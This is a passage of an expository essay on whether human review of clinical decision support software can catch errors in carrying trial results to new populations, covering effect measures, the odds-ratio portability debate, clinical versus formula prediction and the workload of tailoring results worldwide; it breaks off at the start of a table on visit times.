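# Human-in-the-loop supervision of automated medical decisions: what it can and cannot substitute for when systems are used worldwide

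## How a medical result is carried from one group of patients to another

Medical studies measure what happens to their participants, and doctors use the results to treat other people. Someone has to judge what a finding in one group implies for another, whose members may be older, sicker or more likely to suffer the outcome in question. Doctors have long done this themselves, with help from guidelines, but software now does part of it for them. This software, called *clinical decision support*, gives a clinician predictions or recommendations about a particular patient, and one vendor can sell the same product to hospitals in many countries.

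A common safeguard is to keep a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. The protection this gives depends on where errors enter the process, so it helps to trace a result from start to finish.

### From study to patient

The *source population* of a medical result is the people researchers studied to obtain it or, for a predictive model, the people whose data trained it. The *target population* is the people to whom somebody wants to apply it. The two often differ. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give the example of cancer trials, which widely underrepresent African Americans despite their increased risk of many cancers. A physician may base a patient's treatment on a trial that enrolled nobody like that patient.

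Degtiar and Rose group the possible differences into four kinds: differences in the people, the setting (geography, type of health centre), how staff deliver the treatment (timing, dosage, training), and how researchers record the outcome. Most of the statistical methods they review correct for differences between the people and assume that the other three kinds are absent, which is a strong assumption for a tool used in many health systems.

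Between the source and the target, an *analyst* turns study data into a conclusion or a rule without seeing the patients it will be applied to. The analyst could be a trial statistician, a guideline author or a software developer, and the product could be a sentence in a guideline, a formula or a trained model. A *reviewing clinician* then accepts, changes or rejects the output for one patient. A person can therefore intervene either when the data and assumptions are being handled or at the point of care, where the clinician sees the patient but often only the final number from the analysis.

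### Treatment effects and risk predictions

People easily confuse two kinds of number that are carried from one group of patients to another. A *risk prediction* is the probability that a person will have some outcome. A *treatment effect* is a comparison between two risks for the same people, one with the treatment and one without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so researchers compare averages. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) describes the randomised trial as the standard way to do this. In such a trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, which makes the two groups comparable.

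The most important prediction for a treatment decision is the *baseline risk*, the probability of the outcome without the treatment. Trials are a poor source of estimates of this risk. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) points out that very few studies are large enough to estimate risk separately in every kind of patient. Trial participants are also a select group. In cancer trials they tend to be younger and healthier than ordinary patients, according to comparisons cited in *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues, 2026).

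So clinicians take the effect from a trial and the baseline risk from a large cohort, a registry or their own impression. The essay *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, by the medical researcher Anders Huitfeldt, describes the usual procedure, in which the doctor guesses the patient's untreated risk from visible markers of the condition and multiplies it by the published risk ratio.

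How much a patient gains or loses in absolute terms depends on both the baseline risk and the treatment's relative effect. Shook-Sa and colleagues study endocrine therapy, a hormone-blocking treatment for early breast cancer. Women whose cancer has reached the lymph nodes under the arm generally gain more from a given treatment than women whose cancer has not, because their baseline risk of dying of the disease is higher. When the absolute gain is small, the side effects may outweigh it, even if the relative effect is just as large.

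### Four measures of one effect

An *effect measure* is a number that compares risk with and without treatment. In the study, p₀ is the risk without treatment and p₁ is the risk with it. If we assume that any effect measure has the same value in a new patient as in the study, we can use it to predict that patient's risk under treatment from their baseline risk, b.

| Measure | Definition | Predicted risk if treated |
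|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio (RR) | p₁ / p₀ | b × RR |
| Survival ratio (SR) | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | 1 − (1 − b) × SR |
| Risk difference (RD) | p₁ − p₀ | b + RD |
| Odds ratio (OR) | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | o / (1 + o), where o = OR × b / (1 − b) |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The survival ratio is the risk ratio for avoiding the outcome, and the name is used even when the outcome is nonfatal, such as a rash. It is the least familiar of the four measures. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, list the other three, plus the number needed to treat, as the measures readers most often see in trials with yes-or-no outcomes.

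Colnet and colleagues compute several measures of treatment effect on data about blood-pressure drugs and stroke. Over five years, the risk of stroke without treatment was 1.5% for patients with mildly raised pressure and 20% for those with moderately raised pressure. The risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups, but the risk difference was 0.6 percentage points in the mild group and 8 in the moderate group. Doctors would have to treat 167 patients in the mild group to prevent one stroke, compared with 13 in the moderate group.

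An *effect modifier* is a characteristic that the size of a treatment's effect depends on. Whether a characteristic is an effect modifier can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. In the stroke data, blood pressure modifies the drug's effect on the difference scale but not on the ratio scale.

Whenever a treatment has any effect and baseline risk varies between populations, at most one of these four measures can be constant across them. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains the arithmetic. It is a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Anyone who applies one measure unchanged to a new population therefore assumes that the other three change.

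### One trial, one patient and two very different answers

*Count the living or the dead?*, a post by Martin Modrák on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives an example. In a trial, a drug that is helpful overall has thrombosis (a blood clot) as a side effect, which occurs in 1% of the untreated group and 2% of the treated group. A doctor is considering the drug for a patient whose baseline risk of thrombosis is 5%. What will the risk be if the patient takes it?

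*Risk ratio.* The trial gives 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. The patient's risk under treatment is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, or 10%.

The trial's odds ratio is (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 2.02. The patient's baseline odds are 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053, and multiplying by 2.02 gives odds of about 0.106. Converting these odds back to a risk gives 0.106 / 1.106 ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%.

The survival ratio in the trial is 0.98 / 0.99 ≈ 0.990. The patient's chance of avoiding thrombosis is therefore 0.95 × 0.990 ≈ 0.940, so the risk is about 6%.

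*Risk difference.* The trial gives 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. Adding one point to 5% gives 6%.

There is no mistake in any of these calculations. All four rules fit the trial perfectly, since each returns 2% for a patient whose baseline risk is 1%. They part company only when the baseline moves away from what the trial saw, and then they part quickly:

| Baseline risk | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Survival ratio | Risk difference |
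|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 9.6% | 6.0% | 6% |
| 20% | 40% | 33.6% | 20.8% | 21% |
| 60% | 120% | 75.2% | 60.4% | 61% |

Critics have long objected that the risk ratio can produce impossible figures, such as the 120% here. The middle rows are more troubling because every figure in them looks plausible.

The choice between the two ratios could easily change a treatment decision, even when the trial, the patient and the values are the same. Suppose the drug would prevent some other event, about as bad as a clot, in 3 of every 100 patients like this one. Using the risk ratio, the doctor would estimate 5 extra clots per 100 patients and should withhold the drug, but using the survival ratio, the estimate would be about 1 and the doctor should prescribe it.

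The choice of rule matters even when clinicians do not know a patient's individual risk precisely. One reader of Modrák's post objected that they often know only whether it is above or below average, which is surely right. But if a doctor can say only that the baseline is between 3% and 8%, the predicted risk is 6% to 16% under the risk ratio and 4% to 9% under the survival ratio. The drug itself adds 3 to 8 points under the risk ratio and about 1 point under the survival ratio. Uncertainty about the baseline matters more under the risk ratio, which doubles any error in it.

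Another reader wanted researchers to report every effect measure, with evidence on how stable each one is, and to leave the conclusion to medical experts. This hides nothing, but it leaves a clinician to choose between "10%" and "6%" while a patient waits, even though the analyst has not resolved which figure to use.

A third person said that people just want to know what percentage get the disease with and without the vaccine or drug. One of the people who wrote *Shall we count the living or the dead?* agreed entirely, and replied that the dispute is about how to work out those percentages for people the study did not cover.

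That reply separates how a result is presented from the predicted risk itself, two issues that are often confused. Colnet and colleagues cite two studies from 1992 in which the scale used to report a result changed physicians' willingness to treat, and *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) also observes that the perceived size of a benefit can shift dramatically with the measure. Better displays might fix that problem, but they would not help the thrombosis patient, whose predicted risk differs between the rules.

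### Software needs a rule too

Even an algorithm with complete control of the decision would have to rely on some quantity when it extrapolates from the study to the patient. Huitfeldt made this point in an online discussion of his preprint with colleagues, replying to a commenter who complained that doctors still do in their heads what a machine should do. The commenter wanted a decision tree to weigh a patient's symptoms, traits and preferences and choose the medication. The person who writes the algorithm has to tell it which quantity to use, and experts disagree about the answer.

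Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, correctly notes that the Cochrane handbook and the guidelines of GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, both explicitly instruct clinicians to combine a patient's baseline risk with the relative risk. GRADE's own program, GRADEpro, does this calculation. Schünemann and colleagues give an example table for compression stockings on long flights. With a risk ratio of 0.10 for symptomless leg clots, an assumed risk of 10 per 1,000 falls to 1 per 1,000, and an assumed risk of 20 per 1,000 falls to 2. They state that such tables assume a consistent relative effect. They also warn that the confidence intervals leave out any uncertainty in the assumed baseline risk, a caveat that a busy reader could miss.

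Several empirical studies cited by Schünemann and colleagues support the convention, finding that relative measures varied less between settings than absolute ones. Huitfeldt and colleagues also find the evidence for a stable risk ratio convincing for treatments that *reduce* risk. For side effects, they would use the survival ratio instead (a rule called the switch relative risk makes this change automatically), but they concede that nobody has properly tested whether the survival ratio is stable in those cases. For the thrombosis patient, the convention therefore gives 10% and its critics' method gives 6%, with little direct evidence for choosing between them.

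A rule can also get into software without anyone deciding on it. One commenter on Modrák's post pointed out that using a regression model already means assuming that something is the same across groups. Suppose an analyst fits a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to data from a Norwegian trial and controls for sex. This assumes that the odds ratio is the same in Norwegian men and women. Carrying the result to the United States requires the further assumption that some effect measure is the same in both countries. A developer who may see the regression as a routine choice of method has therefore already settled part of how the result will be transferred.

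Large databases do not remove the need for a rule, but they change what it has to supply. Shook-Sa and colleagues had English registry data on women who received endocrine therapy, so they could see the risk *with* treatment. They could not see the risk those same women would have faced without it, and untreated women in ordinary care differ in ways the registry may not capture. They therefore ran the usual calculation backwards, using a relative effect from trials to estimate the risk without treatment from the risk with it. In the simplest version, the change in risk due to treatment equals the observed risk × (1 − 1/RR), where RR is the risk ratio. To use invented figures, if 12% of treated women die and the risk ratio is 0.6, their risk without treatment would have been 12% / 0.6 = 20%, so treatment lowered it by 8 percentage points. Every step after the observed risk assumes that the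 trial's ratio holds in England's clinics.

An analyst could also carry over the risks themselves instead of an effect measure. This means taking the outcomes of treated and untreated trial participants, adjusting each for age, illness and so on, and estimating what would happen in the target population. In principle, this avoids the dispute over which scale to use, but the analyst must adjust for everything that affects the outcome and differs between the two populations. Carrying an effect requires adjusting only for the effect modifiers on the chosen scale, usually a much shorter list, but the analyst also needs to know how people in the target population fare, either without the treatment or, as in the English registry, with it.

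*Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (Robertson, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on real data. It used the National Lung Screening Trial, which randomised heavy smokers and former smokers aged 55 to 74 at 33 American centres to low-dose CT scans or chest X-rays. The target population was people in the US who would have qualified for the trial, represented by 951 people from a 2005 national health survey. Low-dose CT screening was not yet readily available, so the survey showed how many such people died without it.

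Over six years, 153 of the 951 survey participants died, about 16%. In the trial, 3,265 of 51,274 died, about 6% before adjustment. The researchers applied the trial's risks to the survey group, adjusting for demographics, smoking history and illnesses such as diabetes and emphysema, but this closed only part of the gap. Predicted six-year mortality without CT screening was still about 7 percentage points below the survey's. When they instead applied only the trial's risk ratio to the survey's own mortality, they estimated that CT screening would lower the six-year risk of death by 1.23 percentage points.

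This is good evidence against carrying over the raw risks in that case, even with a reasonable list of adjustments. It is much weaker evidence for carrying over the risk ratio. Robertson and colleagues report that the risk ratio method matched the observed baseline mortality, but the method takes that mortality from the survey, so a match was almost guaranteed. None of the 951 people received CT screening, so the data cannot show whether the trial's ratio would have held for them.

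### What a reviewer can see

A screen might show the reviewing clinician a predicted risk of 10% for the earlier patient, whose baseline risk is 5%. The clinician may know something that never reached the record, such as a clot last year, and can correct the software's estimate. Review at the point of care seems well suited to filling this sort of gap.

The 5% could instead be wrong for everybody at this hospital because the software's baseline risks come from patients in another country. Nobody can detect that from one patient, so someone has to compare the predictions with outcomes across many patients.

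The choice of rule is even harder for a clinician to see at the bedside. Nothing about the patient shows whether the 10% should have been 6%, and the outcome will not settle it either, because both figures allow for a clot or no clot. On a rough calculation, a clinic would have to follow about 300 treated patients, all with a true baseline risk of 5%, to tell the two figures apart with the statistical confidence that trials usually aim for. An analyst can examine the assumption before the software reaches anyone, but an analyst's mistake applies to every patient in every country that uses the product.

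Regulators nonetheless rely on human review as a safeguard for medical software, and hospitals often treat the clinician's approval as the final check. Which of these can a reviewer do: supply the missing fact about one patient, correct a baseline risk that is wrong for a whole population, or revise the rule for transferring results that someone chose long before the patient arrived?

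## The argument that an analyst must tailor conclusions to each situation

Of the three jobs a reviewer might do, revising the rule for transferring results is the one where a human expert seems hardest to replace. If no single rule is safe, perhaps there should be no standing rule at all. An analyst who knows the drug, the disease and the local hospitals would look at each new use and work out what the evidence implies there. Set out in steps, the argument is:

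1. The effect of a treatment varies between populations.
2. No effect measure stays constant across all treatments and populations.
3. Which measure comes closest to constant depends on the treatment and the setting.
4. Therefore somebody with knowledge of the subject has to decide case by case.

Few people defend all four steps. The economist Manski (2017), in *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty*, thinks that human populations rarely respond uniformly to treatment. Mengli Xiao, Haitao Chu and other biostatisticians and epidemiologists deny that any measure is constant everywhere. A philosophical paper, *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care*, argues that the most stable measure depends on the treatment. The conclusion appears most plainly in the comments under *Count the living or the dead?*, where the reader who wanted to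 leave it to medical experts says that anyone who cannot handle that much complexity does not qualify as a medical expert.

If the best measure depends on the treatment and the setting, the choice of measure must take both into account, but a written rule can do that too. The switch relative risk, for example, is a rule whose only input is whether the treatment raises or lowers the risk. The conclusion that an analyst must make the choice follows only if some of the relevant facts cannot be written into a rule, or if nobody has yet managed to do so.

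### How much do relative effects vary?

The statistician Harrell (2018), in *Viewpoints on Heterogeneity of Treatment Effect and Precision Medicine*, thinks people exaggerate the variation in treatment effects that motivates the argument. He attributes much of it to differences in baseline risk. As in the stroke data, the same relative effect gives a larger absolute benefit to patients at higher risk, whatever the cause, so a trial split by age or by other illnesses will show that older or sicker patients gain more. Harrell calls this *risk magnification*. He says that evidence for variation in *relative* effects is minimal outside the molecular typing of tumours, although he mentions in a footnote that a colleague claims to have strong counterexamples.

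Tailoring an estimate to one group also makes it less precise. If a trial contains two equally large groups of patients, an estimate of the effect in one group uses half the data, so it has twice the variance of the overall average. On the usual measure of error (variance plus squared bias), the separate estimate is more accurate only if that group's true effect differs from the average by more than the average's own standard error. Harrell notes that even in the best situation, detecting a difference in effect between groups takes four times the sample needed for the average effect. An analyst who adjusts a result for a new population based on little evidence may well make it less accurate.

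Harrell's direct evidence for uniform effects is weaker. He cites a review of 208 studies in which the variance of outcomes was on average slightly smaller with treatment, at 0.89 times that of the controls. If patients responded very differently to a treatment, one might expect it to increase the variance. But a treatment that helps the worst-off patients most would also reduce the variance, so the review does not rule out varied effects.

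In *Variability of relative treatment effect among populations*, Murad, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked the assumption on a much larger scale. They took 27,692 meta-analyses (statistical combinations of several studies) from Cochrane's database, each with at least four studies and a yes-or-no outcome. They grouped the studies in each one by baseline risk and tested whether the relative effect differed between the groups. The difference was statistically significant in 12% to 25% of the meta-analyses, depending on the method, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share rose with the number of studies and the range of baseline risks, which suggests that the smaller meta-analyses were missing real differences.

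So it is reasonable to assume a constant relative effect, but the assumption fails fairly often. Current guideline practice still relies on it. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025), GRADE's recent guidance on judging inconsistent results, addresses yes-or-no outcomes whose relative effects stay consistent across baseline risks while their absolute effects vary.

### The quarrel over the odds ratio

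The analyst would have much less to decide if one measure carried over to every setting. Doi and colleagues claim that the odds ratio does. They proposed that it replace the risk ratio throughout clinical research and defended the proposal in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), where "portable" means that the odds ratio's value does not depend on baseline risk. They would still convert the final result into risks so that people can understand it, and they supply software for this.

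The mathematical part of their case is sound. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) sets out the limits. When the baseline risk is 50%, the risk ratio cannot exceed 2, because no risk exceeds 100%, and the risk difference must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The odds ratio can still take any value from zero upwards. An odds ratio of 3 is possible at any baseline risk strictly between 0 and 100%, but a risk ratio of 3 is impossible once the baseline passes one third. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) still gives this argument as a reason for caution about switching to the risk ratio.

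This proves that an odds ratio can be the same in every population, but whether it is depends on what treatments do to people, so the two sides turned to data.

Doi and colleagues pooled 140,620 trials from 14,960 meta-analyses and found no relation between the odds ratio and baseline risk. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR “portable” in meta-analysis?*, object that pooling trials of entirely different treatments could hide a relation that exists for each treatment separately. The useful comparison is between trials of the same treatment.

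They made that comparison in 40,243 Cochrane meta-analyses with at least three studies each. For each one, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the order of the studies by odds ratio follows their order by baseline risk. In nearly half of the meta-analyses, the correlation was stronger than 0.5 in either direction. It was mostly negative, meaning studies with lower baseline risks tended to report higher odds ratios.

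Chance could account for part of the "nearly half" figure. With three studies and no real relation, chance produces a rank correlation beyond 0.5 in either direction a third of the time, and with four studies it does so 42% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the tendency toward negative correlations, since it would produce positive and negative ones equally often. But part of that tendency could be an artefact, because the control group's results are used to calculate both the baseline risk and the odds ratio. If a control group happens to have unusually many events, the study will overestimate the baseline risk and underestimate the odds ratio. The data are evidence against a universally constant odds ratio, though probably weaker evidence than "nearly half" implies.

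The two sides also disagree about a peculiarity of the odds ratio called *non-collapsibility*. Xiao and colleagues adapt a standard example in which half the patients are at high risk and half at low risk:

| Patients | Risk if treated | Risk if untreated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk half | 80% | 60% | 2.67 |
| Low-risk half | 40% | 20% | 2.67 |
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 2.25 |

The odds ratio is 2.67 in each half but 2.25 overall, even though the treated and untreated groups are perfectly comparable. Doi and colleagues correctly reply that this is expected behaviour and not a bias, but it still causes errors when a result is applied to a different mix of patients. A clinic that treats only high-risk patients and applies the published 2.25 would predict a risk of 77% under treatment, when the true figure is 80%. That error is small, but it arises even though no patient responds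 differently from the patients in the trial. An analyst could avoid it by using the odds ratio for high-risk patients, provided the trial measured whatever separates the two halves.

Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, compared how the odds ratio and the risk ratio each relate to baseline risk in 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses. Which measure was portable varied by setting, and they conclude that neither is universally portable. They also accuse Doi and colleagues of circular reasoning for assuming a model with a constant odds ratio and then showing that it is constant in that model. This charge seems right, because anyone could instead assume a constant risk ratio, at baselines low enough to allow it, and "show" that the odds ratio varies with baseline risk.

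Xiao's group recommends a statistical model rather than letting the analyst decide freely. The model treats the control-group and treated-group risks in each trial as a pair and estimates how they vary together across trials. The analyst can then use it to estimate the expected effect at any baseline risk. In their example, which used trials of sumatriptan for acute headache, the effect changed markedly with baseline risk on every measure they tried. The model is itself a general rule, though more flexible than a constant ratio. It needs a good number of trials at different baseline risks, so it can't be fitted for a new drug with only one large trial.

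### Why the treatment matters to the choice

The philosophical case for a choice that depends on the treatment rests on an example that Huitfeldt invented. In it, epidemiologists who know nothing about revolvers run a trial of Russian roulette. One chamber in six holds a bullet, so playing once kills one in six of those who would otherwise have survived the study period. If b is the baseline risk of dying from something else, a player's total risk of death is b + (1 − b)/6.

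*Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* supposes that the trial takes place in a population with a baseline risk of 1%, where 17.5% of the players die. The epidemiologists want to predict the risk for players in a population with a baseline risk of 10%. Their true risk is 25%.

| Measure carried over | Value in the trial | Predicted risk for players |
|---|---|---|
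| Risk difference | 16.5 points | 26.5% |
| Risk ratio | 17.5 | 175% |
| Odds ratio | 21 | 70% |
| Survival ratio | 5/6 | 25% |

The revolver works identically in both places, and only the survival ratio reflects that. The odds ratio is free of mathematical limits and gives a possible figure, but that figure is nearly three times too high, so the odds ratio is not portable here. For a treatment that prevents the outcome, the paper says that the risk ratio tends to work best, for similar reasons. If researchers record survival instead of death as the outcome, the survival ratio and the risk ratio swap roles. The paper concludes that no measure is the most transferable by default, and that blanket claims that one is are probably false.

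The example is artificial, but a real hazard could have the same structure. The paper's suggestion is a potent new opioid on the illegal market, where users cannot measure doses accurately and risk a fatal overdose with each dose.

The paper argues mainly against philosophers who want studies always to report absolute effects. Jan Sprenger and Jacob Stegenga showed that a risk difference, together with the costs and benefits, is enough to choose between two treatments, while a risk ratio alone is not. The paper accepts their proof but notes that it assumes the risk difference applies to the patient in question. When the difference comes from elsewhere, the decision is safe only if the error in transferring it is smaller than the margin by which the treatment looks worthwhile. Anyone who knew the size of that error could correct it. The paper therefore recommends that studies report the risks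 in both groups, so that users can calculate whichever measure suits the treatment.

This is a good reason to base the choice on knowledge of the treatment, but a weaker reason to make the choice again in every place. Somebody who knows how a revolver works needs to pick the survival ratio only once, because that choice holds in every town. Drugs are more complicated, since one drug may act through several routes whose importance may vary from place to place.

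### What an analyst can add

In the same comment thread, Huitfeldt gives a modest version of the case for expertise. He says every regression model will be wrong, so analysts should extrapolate with the model that best fits their biological beliefs about the treatment.

The Pfizer Covid vaccine shows how much a prediction can depend on those beliefs. It had a reported risk ratio of 3.2 for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. *Count the living or the dead?* considers someone with a very high baseline risk of 1%. If the risk ratio holds, vaccination raises that risk to 3.2%. If the survival ratio of 0.999973 holds instead, the risk rises to only 1.0027%. The added risk is about 800 times larger in the first case. Modrák finds the lower figure more plausible because, on his account, the vaccine does not aggravate the usual causes of myocarditis but harms people through very rare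 conditions that otherwise mostly stay hidden. That explanation comes from knowledge of the mechanism, and the reported ratios alone cannot confirm or refute it. The prediction will be wrong if that knowledge is wrong.

An analyst can also identify which differences between places matter. An antibiotic prevents infection unless the bacterium resists it, so the analyst needs to check for resistance in the target population. If a drug causes clots only in people with a certain mutation, the analyst has to adjust for the mutation only where its frequency differs from that in the trial. Both cases require knowledge of the local population.

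How people record outcomes is easier to overlook. One commenter pointed out that the vaccine trial's 95% effectiveness figure was based on positive tests among people who had reported certain symptoms within a certain period, not on a direct count of infections. Participants who guessed from the side effects that they had received the vaccine might have behaved differently about getting tested, and news coverage might later have led more vaccinated people to get their hearts checked. The commenter had no proof that either effect distorted the results, but someone still has to ask whether it did, because the usual statistical methods do not correct for this kind of difference.

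Manski adds that trials differ from ordinary care in more than their participants' health. Participants in a blinded trial do not know whether their pills contain the drug, but ordinary patients do, so the two groups may stop taking them for different reasons. Manski calls it *wishful extrapolation* when researchers assume without good grounds that such differences do not matter.

### How expert judgement compares with formulas

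An analyst may have all this knowledge and still use it badly. Experts disagree even when they use similar evidence. Doi's group and Xiao's group both worked from large collections of meta-analyses and came to opposite recommendations. Manski notes that, in screening women at risk of breast cancer, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network recommends periodic examinations by a clinician and the American Cancer Society recommends against them. Tailored conclusions are also hard to audit. Anyone can rerun a formula on old cases and count its errors, but can check an analyst's judgement this way only if the analyst wrote down the reasons and the prediction before the results came in.

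Psychologists have compared human judgement with formulas since the 1940s. In *mechanical* prediction, a formula or table combines the facts about a person, while in *clinical* prediction a trained person combines them in their head. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 such studies, Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on how they analysed the data, and clinical prediction in 6% to 16%. The two methods were about equally accurate in the rest. Manski quotes their conclusion that the pattern held in general medicine and in mental health, and for both inexperienced and experienced judges.

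That is a poor result for unaided judgement, even with so many ties, because a formula that only equals an expert is usually cheaper and easier to check. But the participants in these studies were predicting outcomes for individuals, not choosing an effect measure or deciding whether a trial applies in another country, so the results are only indirect evidence about the tailoring argument.

The classic reply is that a rare, decisive fact can make any formula's prediction wrong. Suppose a formula accurately predicts whether a man will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. No designer can list every such fact in advance, but a person who is present will often notice one.

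Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl discussed the broken-leg example in a 1989 review that Manski covers at length. In the limited research then available, clinicians saw both the formula's conclusion and the extra facts, and could override the formula. Overall accuracy was higher when they never overrode it, because they treated too many cases as exceptions.

In a yes-or-no prediction, overriding a formula improves accuracy only if the formula is more likely to be wrong than right about that patient. Suppose a formula is right for 80 patients in 100, and a clinician overrides it for ten patients. One has a decisive fact that makes the formula wrong, and the other nine merely look unusual. Overriding the formula for the first patient corrects an error. If the formula is as reliable for the other nine as it is in general, overriding it for them corrects about two errors and creates about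 seven. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians who overrode the formula more sparingly might gain an advantage, but in 1989 nobody had tested this properly.

### When clinicians should beat a guideline

Manski asks when clinicians deciding for themselves do better than a fixed guideline. He starts with ideal clinicians, who know the true probability of each outcome given everything they can observe about a patient, and who choose the treatment that is best for that patient on average. He also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect anyone else. Under these conditions, a guideline can never do better than the clinicians. It can match them if it uses all the facts they use, but may do worse if it uses fewer.

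Guidelines usually take into account fewer facts about a patient than a clinician can. Some breast cancer guidelines rely on a risk calculator with eight inputs, one of which is how many of a woman's close female relatives have had the disease. A clinician can also ask how many such relatives she has in total and how old they are. The calculator leaves this out, although one case among two elderly sisters indicates a different risk from one case among six young ones.

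Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, allows that there may be good reasons to follow guidelines when a health system is short of resources or the disease is infectious. In both situations, one patient's care affects others.

Real clinicians do not know the true probabilities, and psychological research suggests that they often estimate them badly. Manski nonetheless argues that this does not establish that guidelines are better. The research compared predictions and did not examine how well clinicians judge what their patients want. Most of it also scored yes-or-no predictions. A clinician who says "no, this patient will not get the disease" may mean a risk of 4% or 40%, and treatment decisions often depend on that difference.

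A wrong probability can also lead to the right decision. Suppose a patient values staying healthy without treatment at 1 and getting the disease at 0 (all numbers here are invented). A preventive treatment always works, but its side effects reduce the value of a healthy life to 0.95. The treatment is worthwhile if the risk of disease is above (1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0), or 5%. A clinician who mistakes an 8% risk for 20% still decides correctly, while one who mistakes 4% for 6% does not. Accuracy matters most near the threshold, and overall accuracy scores do not measure it there separately.

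Manski therefore sees a choice between two imperfect systems, and which is better depends on the setting. He is no less critical of the people who write guidelines, since the wishful extrapolation is often theirs. An analyst who tailors conclusions is in much the same position, relying on judgement to fill gaps in the data.

Manski also questions whether variation between experts is always a fault. When nobody knows which of two treatments is better, giving everyone the same one risks harming everyone. He would randomly split similar patients between the two, which limits the damage and shows over time which treatment works better. Ordinary disagreement between analysts or clinicians also limits the damage to some extent, but it reveals little about which treatment works better because the patients who get each one differ in ways that nobody controlled.

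For an analyst, the equivalent of a broken leg is a fact about a whole population, such as widespread resistance to an antibiotic or a hospital system that records strokes differently. An analyst could keep a default rule and depart from it only for a fact of this kind, recording the fact and its source before the software goes into use. Others could then check whether the departures improved the predictions. It is unclear whether analysts would make exceptions more sparingly than the clinicians did.

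## Why expert judgement does not stretch to worldwide use

An analyst who departs from a default rule only for a good reason still has to look for that reason everywhere hospitals use the software. Whether anyone can do this depends partly on how many places there are to check. Clinicians are supposed to catch what the analysts miss, but what they can catch also depends partly on how many minutes they have for each patient and how many patients they see.

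### The analyst's labour

Suppose a hypothetical clinical decision support product covers 500 treatments, predicts the same 10 outcomes for each, such as stroke, thrombosis and death, and serves 100 populations that differ enough that a conclusion for one may not hold for another. Tailoring every conclusion to each population would take 500 × 10 × 100 = 500,000 judgements. At one hour per judgement and 2,000 working hours a year, one analyst would need 250 years.

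A staff of 250 could finish this work in a year, but an hour per judgement is far too short. To extend the lung screening trial's results to other Americans, Robertson and colleagues had to find a suitable survey, choose the adjustments and compare several methods, and they still couldn't check whether the trial's risk ratio held. At a week per judgement, the total would be 10,000 working years.

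The count also leaves out drug combinations and the need for updates. Patients often take several drugs at once, and 500 treatments make 124,750 possible pairs. Tailoring a conclusion to every pair, outcome and population would take about 125 million judgements, although doctors would never prescribe most of those pairs. Judgements also go out of date as bacteria become resistant and new trials appear. If each one lasts five years, the original 250 working years of work must be repeated every five years, which requires a permanent staff of 50.

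A sensible organisation wouldn't make every judgement from scratch. Most of them break down into parts, and analysts can reuse many of the parts across treatments or places:

| What the analyst needs to know | Varies with | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| How the treatment acts, and so which effect measure suits it | Treatment, outcome | 5,000 |
| Which characteristics are effect modifiers | Treatment, outcome | 5,000 |
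| How common each effect modifier is (say there are 50) | Modifier, population | 5,000 |
| How local hospitals record each outcome | Outcome, population | 1,000 |
| Baseline risk (for, say, 50 conditions) | Condition, outcome, population | 50,000 |
| How local staff deliver the treatment | Treatment, population | 50,000 |

That makes 116,000 items, or 58 working years at an hour each, which is less than a quarter of the original figure.

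Once analysts have worked out how a treatment acts, they can share the answer. But a pharmacologist in Oslo who knows how an antibiotic kills bacteria can't work out what share of the bacteria in Malawi resist it unless somebody takes samples there. About 106,000 of the 116,000 items are local facts like this, and an expert who doesn't have them can only guess.

This breakdown assumes that the parts add up to the whole. The case for tailoring is strongest when they don't, because something about a place changes a treatment's effect in a way nobody thought to list. To search for such cases, an analyst has to go back to all 500,000 combinations. Even at three minutes each, which is hardly enough time to tailor anything, that would take 12.5 working years.

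### The clinician's time

Some places have far fewer clinicians than others to catch the remaining mismatches. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) estimates that the world had 15.1 million doctors in 2023, or 18.8 for every 10,000 people. High-income countries had 36.5 per 10,000, South Asia had 10.0 and sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9. If a doctor has to approve every output, sub-Saharan Africa has about a thirteenth as many potential reviewers per person as high-income countries. The paper also estimates that the world needs 7.1 million more doctors to provide a moderate standard of care, and that figure makes no allowance for checking software.

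Visits are also shorter in poorer countries. *Global health worker visit time variation* (Murphy, Raza and colleagues, 2026) combines studies of how long health workers spend with each patient, and *Drug use patterns at a Kenyan referral hospital* gives a figure for a single busy hospital. The last column below shows the share of an average visit a clinician would spend checking one recommendation, assuming the check takes two minutes.

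| Setting | Average visit | Share taken by a two-minute check |
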